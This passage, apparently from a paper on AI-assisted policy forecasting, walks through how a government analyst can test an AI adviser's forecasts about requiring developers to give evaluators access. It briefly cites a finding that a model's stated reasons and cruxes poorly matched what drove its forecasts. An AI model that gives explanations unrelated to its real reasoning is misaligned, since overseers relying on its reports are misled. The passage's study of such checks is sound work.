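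It may be better to ask a single question about waiting: "If the government runs the trial and then does whatever it thinks best, what is the chance of a shutdown failure?" Hanson's "wait" option, which he suggested to correct biased prices, serves the same purpose in a market. The question resolves normally if the government waits, but to answer it the adviser must predict how sensibly the government will respond to the trial.

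### Reasons behind a number

The forecast chance of a serious incident is 60% without the access law and 50% with it, but the two forecasts don't include the reason for the difference. Evaluators might find flaws that developers then fix, or developers might release fewer models by the end of 2028 because they have to wait for the evaluators. Suppose the evaluators automate their tests in 2027 and the wait disappears. The benefit should survive if it came from fixing flaws, but it will be gone if it came from slower releases. A government that knew only the two probabilities would have no reason to suspect that loss.

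An AI adviser can easily produce a new forecast, but somebody has to realise that one is needed. If the adviser had given its reasons, the government would have known which news to watch for.

Reasons also help people combine forecasts. Two forecasters who agree deserve more weight if each had independent evidence than if they read the same report, but readers can't tell which is the case from the probabilities alone. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Srinivasan and others to address this by collecting forecasters' written rationales instead of probabilities.

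But requiring reasons would exclude some good forecasters. Hanson cites research in which the best bettors on horse races couldn't put their skill into words. Hossain and colleagues' own market therefore lets traders bet without submitting evidence. Even a trader with no new facts may draw a better conclusion from the facts others have supplied.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model that revised forecasts improved them much less when it couldn't read the reasoning behind them. This is some evidence that rationales help language models, but it doesn't show that a minister or a human forecaster would benefit as much. A direct test would give one group of people other forecasters' probabilities, give a second group the same probabilities with the reasons, and compare the groups' scores.

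A stated reason may also differ from what produced the forecast. Reber and colleagues found that the cruxes a model named in advance poorly predicted where its forecasts later disagreed. The analyst can test a reason by changing the facts. If the adviser attributes the law's benefit to fixing flaws, its forecast should change when she tells it that developers may ignore the evaluators' findings.

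### Four checks on a finished decomposition

Before the government relies on a set of forecasts, the analyst can look for what the set leaves out:

1. Suppose that every question has an answer, and ask whether the choice would be settled.
2. Compare the recombined estimate with a direct judgement, and explain any gap.
3. List the claims in the original advice that no question covers.
4. Ask someone who rejects the advice to propose missing questions.

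For the first check, the analyst imagines that the clairvoyant has answered every question for both options. In these answers, the requirement would prevent a shutdown failure and a serious incident but leave only three companies training leading models. She shows the answers to the two ministers, who still disagree. She then asks the minister who opposes the requirement what else she would want to know. If the minister asks whether new companies could enter the market later, the analyst adds that question. If no further fact would change the minister's mind, the remaining disagreement is about values.

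The tree gave a 16 per cent chance of a shutdown failure with the requirement and 24 without it, a benefit of 8 points. In a separate session, the analyst asks the adviser for both probabilities directly, without the tree, and gets 20 and 24, a benefit of 4 points, which is below the government's 5-point bar. When she asks about the gap, the adviser explains that developers who volunteer access tend to be careful anyway, while those who give it only because they must are less careful. In the tree, the chance of a failure with useful access was 10 per cent under either option. Raising it to about 16 per cent under the requirement brings the tree's total to 20.

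Averaging the two benefits would give 6 points and hide the problem. Neither method is automatically reliable, since a direct judgement can be careless and a tree can rest on a false assumption. Comparing them here shows that the decision depends on how developers behave when the law forces them to give access, which is another reason to run the trial first.

To find the claims that no forecast covers, the analyst needs a more detailed record of the advice than the forecasts provide. Della Penna suggests recording which claims depend on which others, and keeping unsupported persuasive language visible to readers without counting it as evidence. In the evaluator example, forecasts cover useful access and shutdown failures, but nobody has asked how likely a leading developer is to move its training abroad. The analyst adds that question for both options.

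The adviser also claimed that developers would have missed the flaws that the evaluators find. No question can settle this, but the analyst could get closer to an answer by having each developer deposit a sealed list of the flaws it knows about before the evaluators report. She could then count how many of the evaluators' findings are missing from that developer's list, though the developer might still have found those flaws later without help.

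For the last check, the analyst invites a critic who thinks the evaluators are a danger. She limits the critic to five questions, so that trivial ones don't obscure the decision, and has her say beforehand what answer would change her mind. The critic asks how likely it is that someone will steal a leading model through an evaluator's account within two years. The adviser says 3 per cent with the requirement and 1 per cent without it. If the critic expects 15 per cent, she and the adviser disagree about the facts, and events may help to settle the dispute. If she accepts 3 per cent and still objects, they disagree about how much a theft matters.

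After all four checks, the government still has to decide how bad a theft or a concentration of power would be compared with a serious incident. It also has to judge whether other developers would behave like the one in the trial, and whether a later parliament would repeal a law that didn't work. None of the checks can test the adviser's view that fewer incidents mean a lower risk of losing control by 2050, so the government has to decide how far to trust it.
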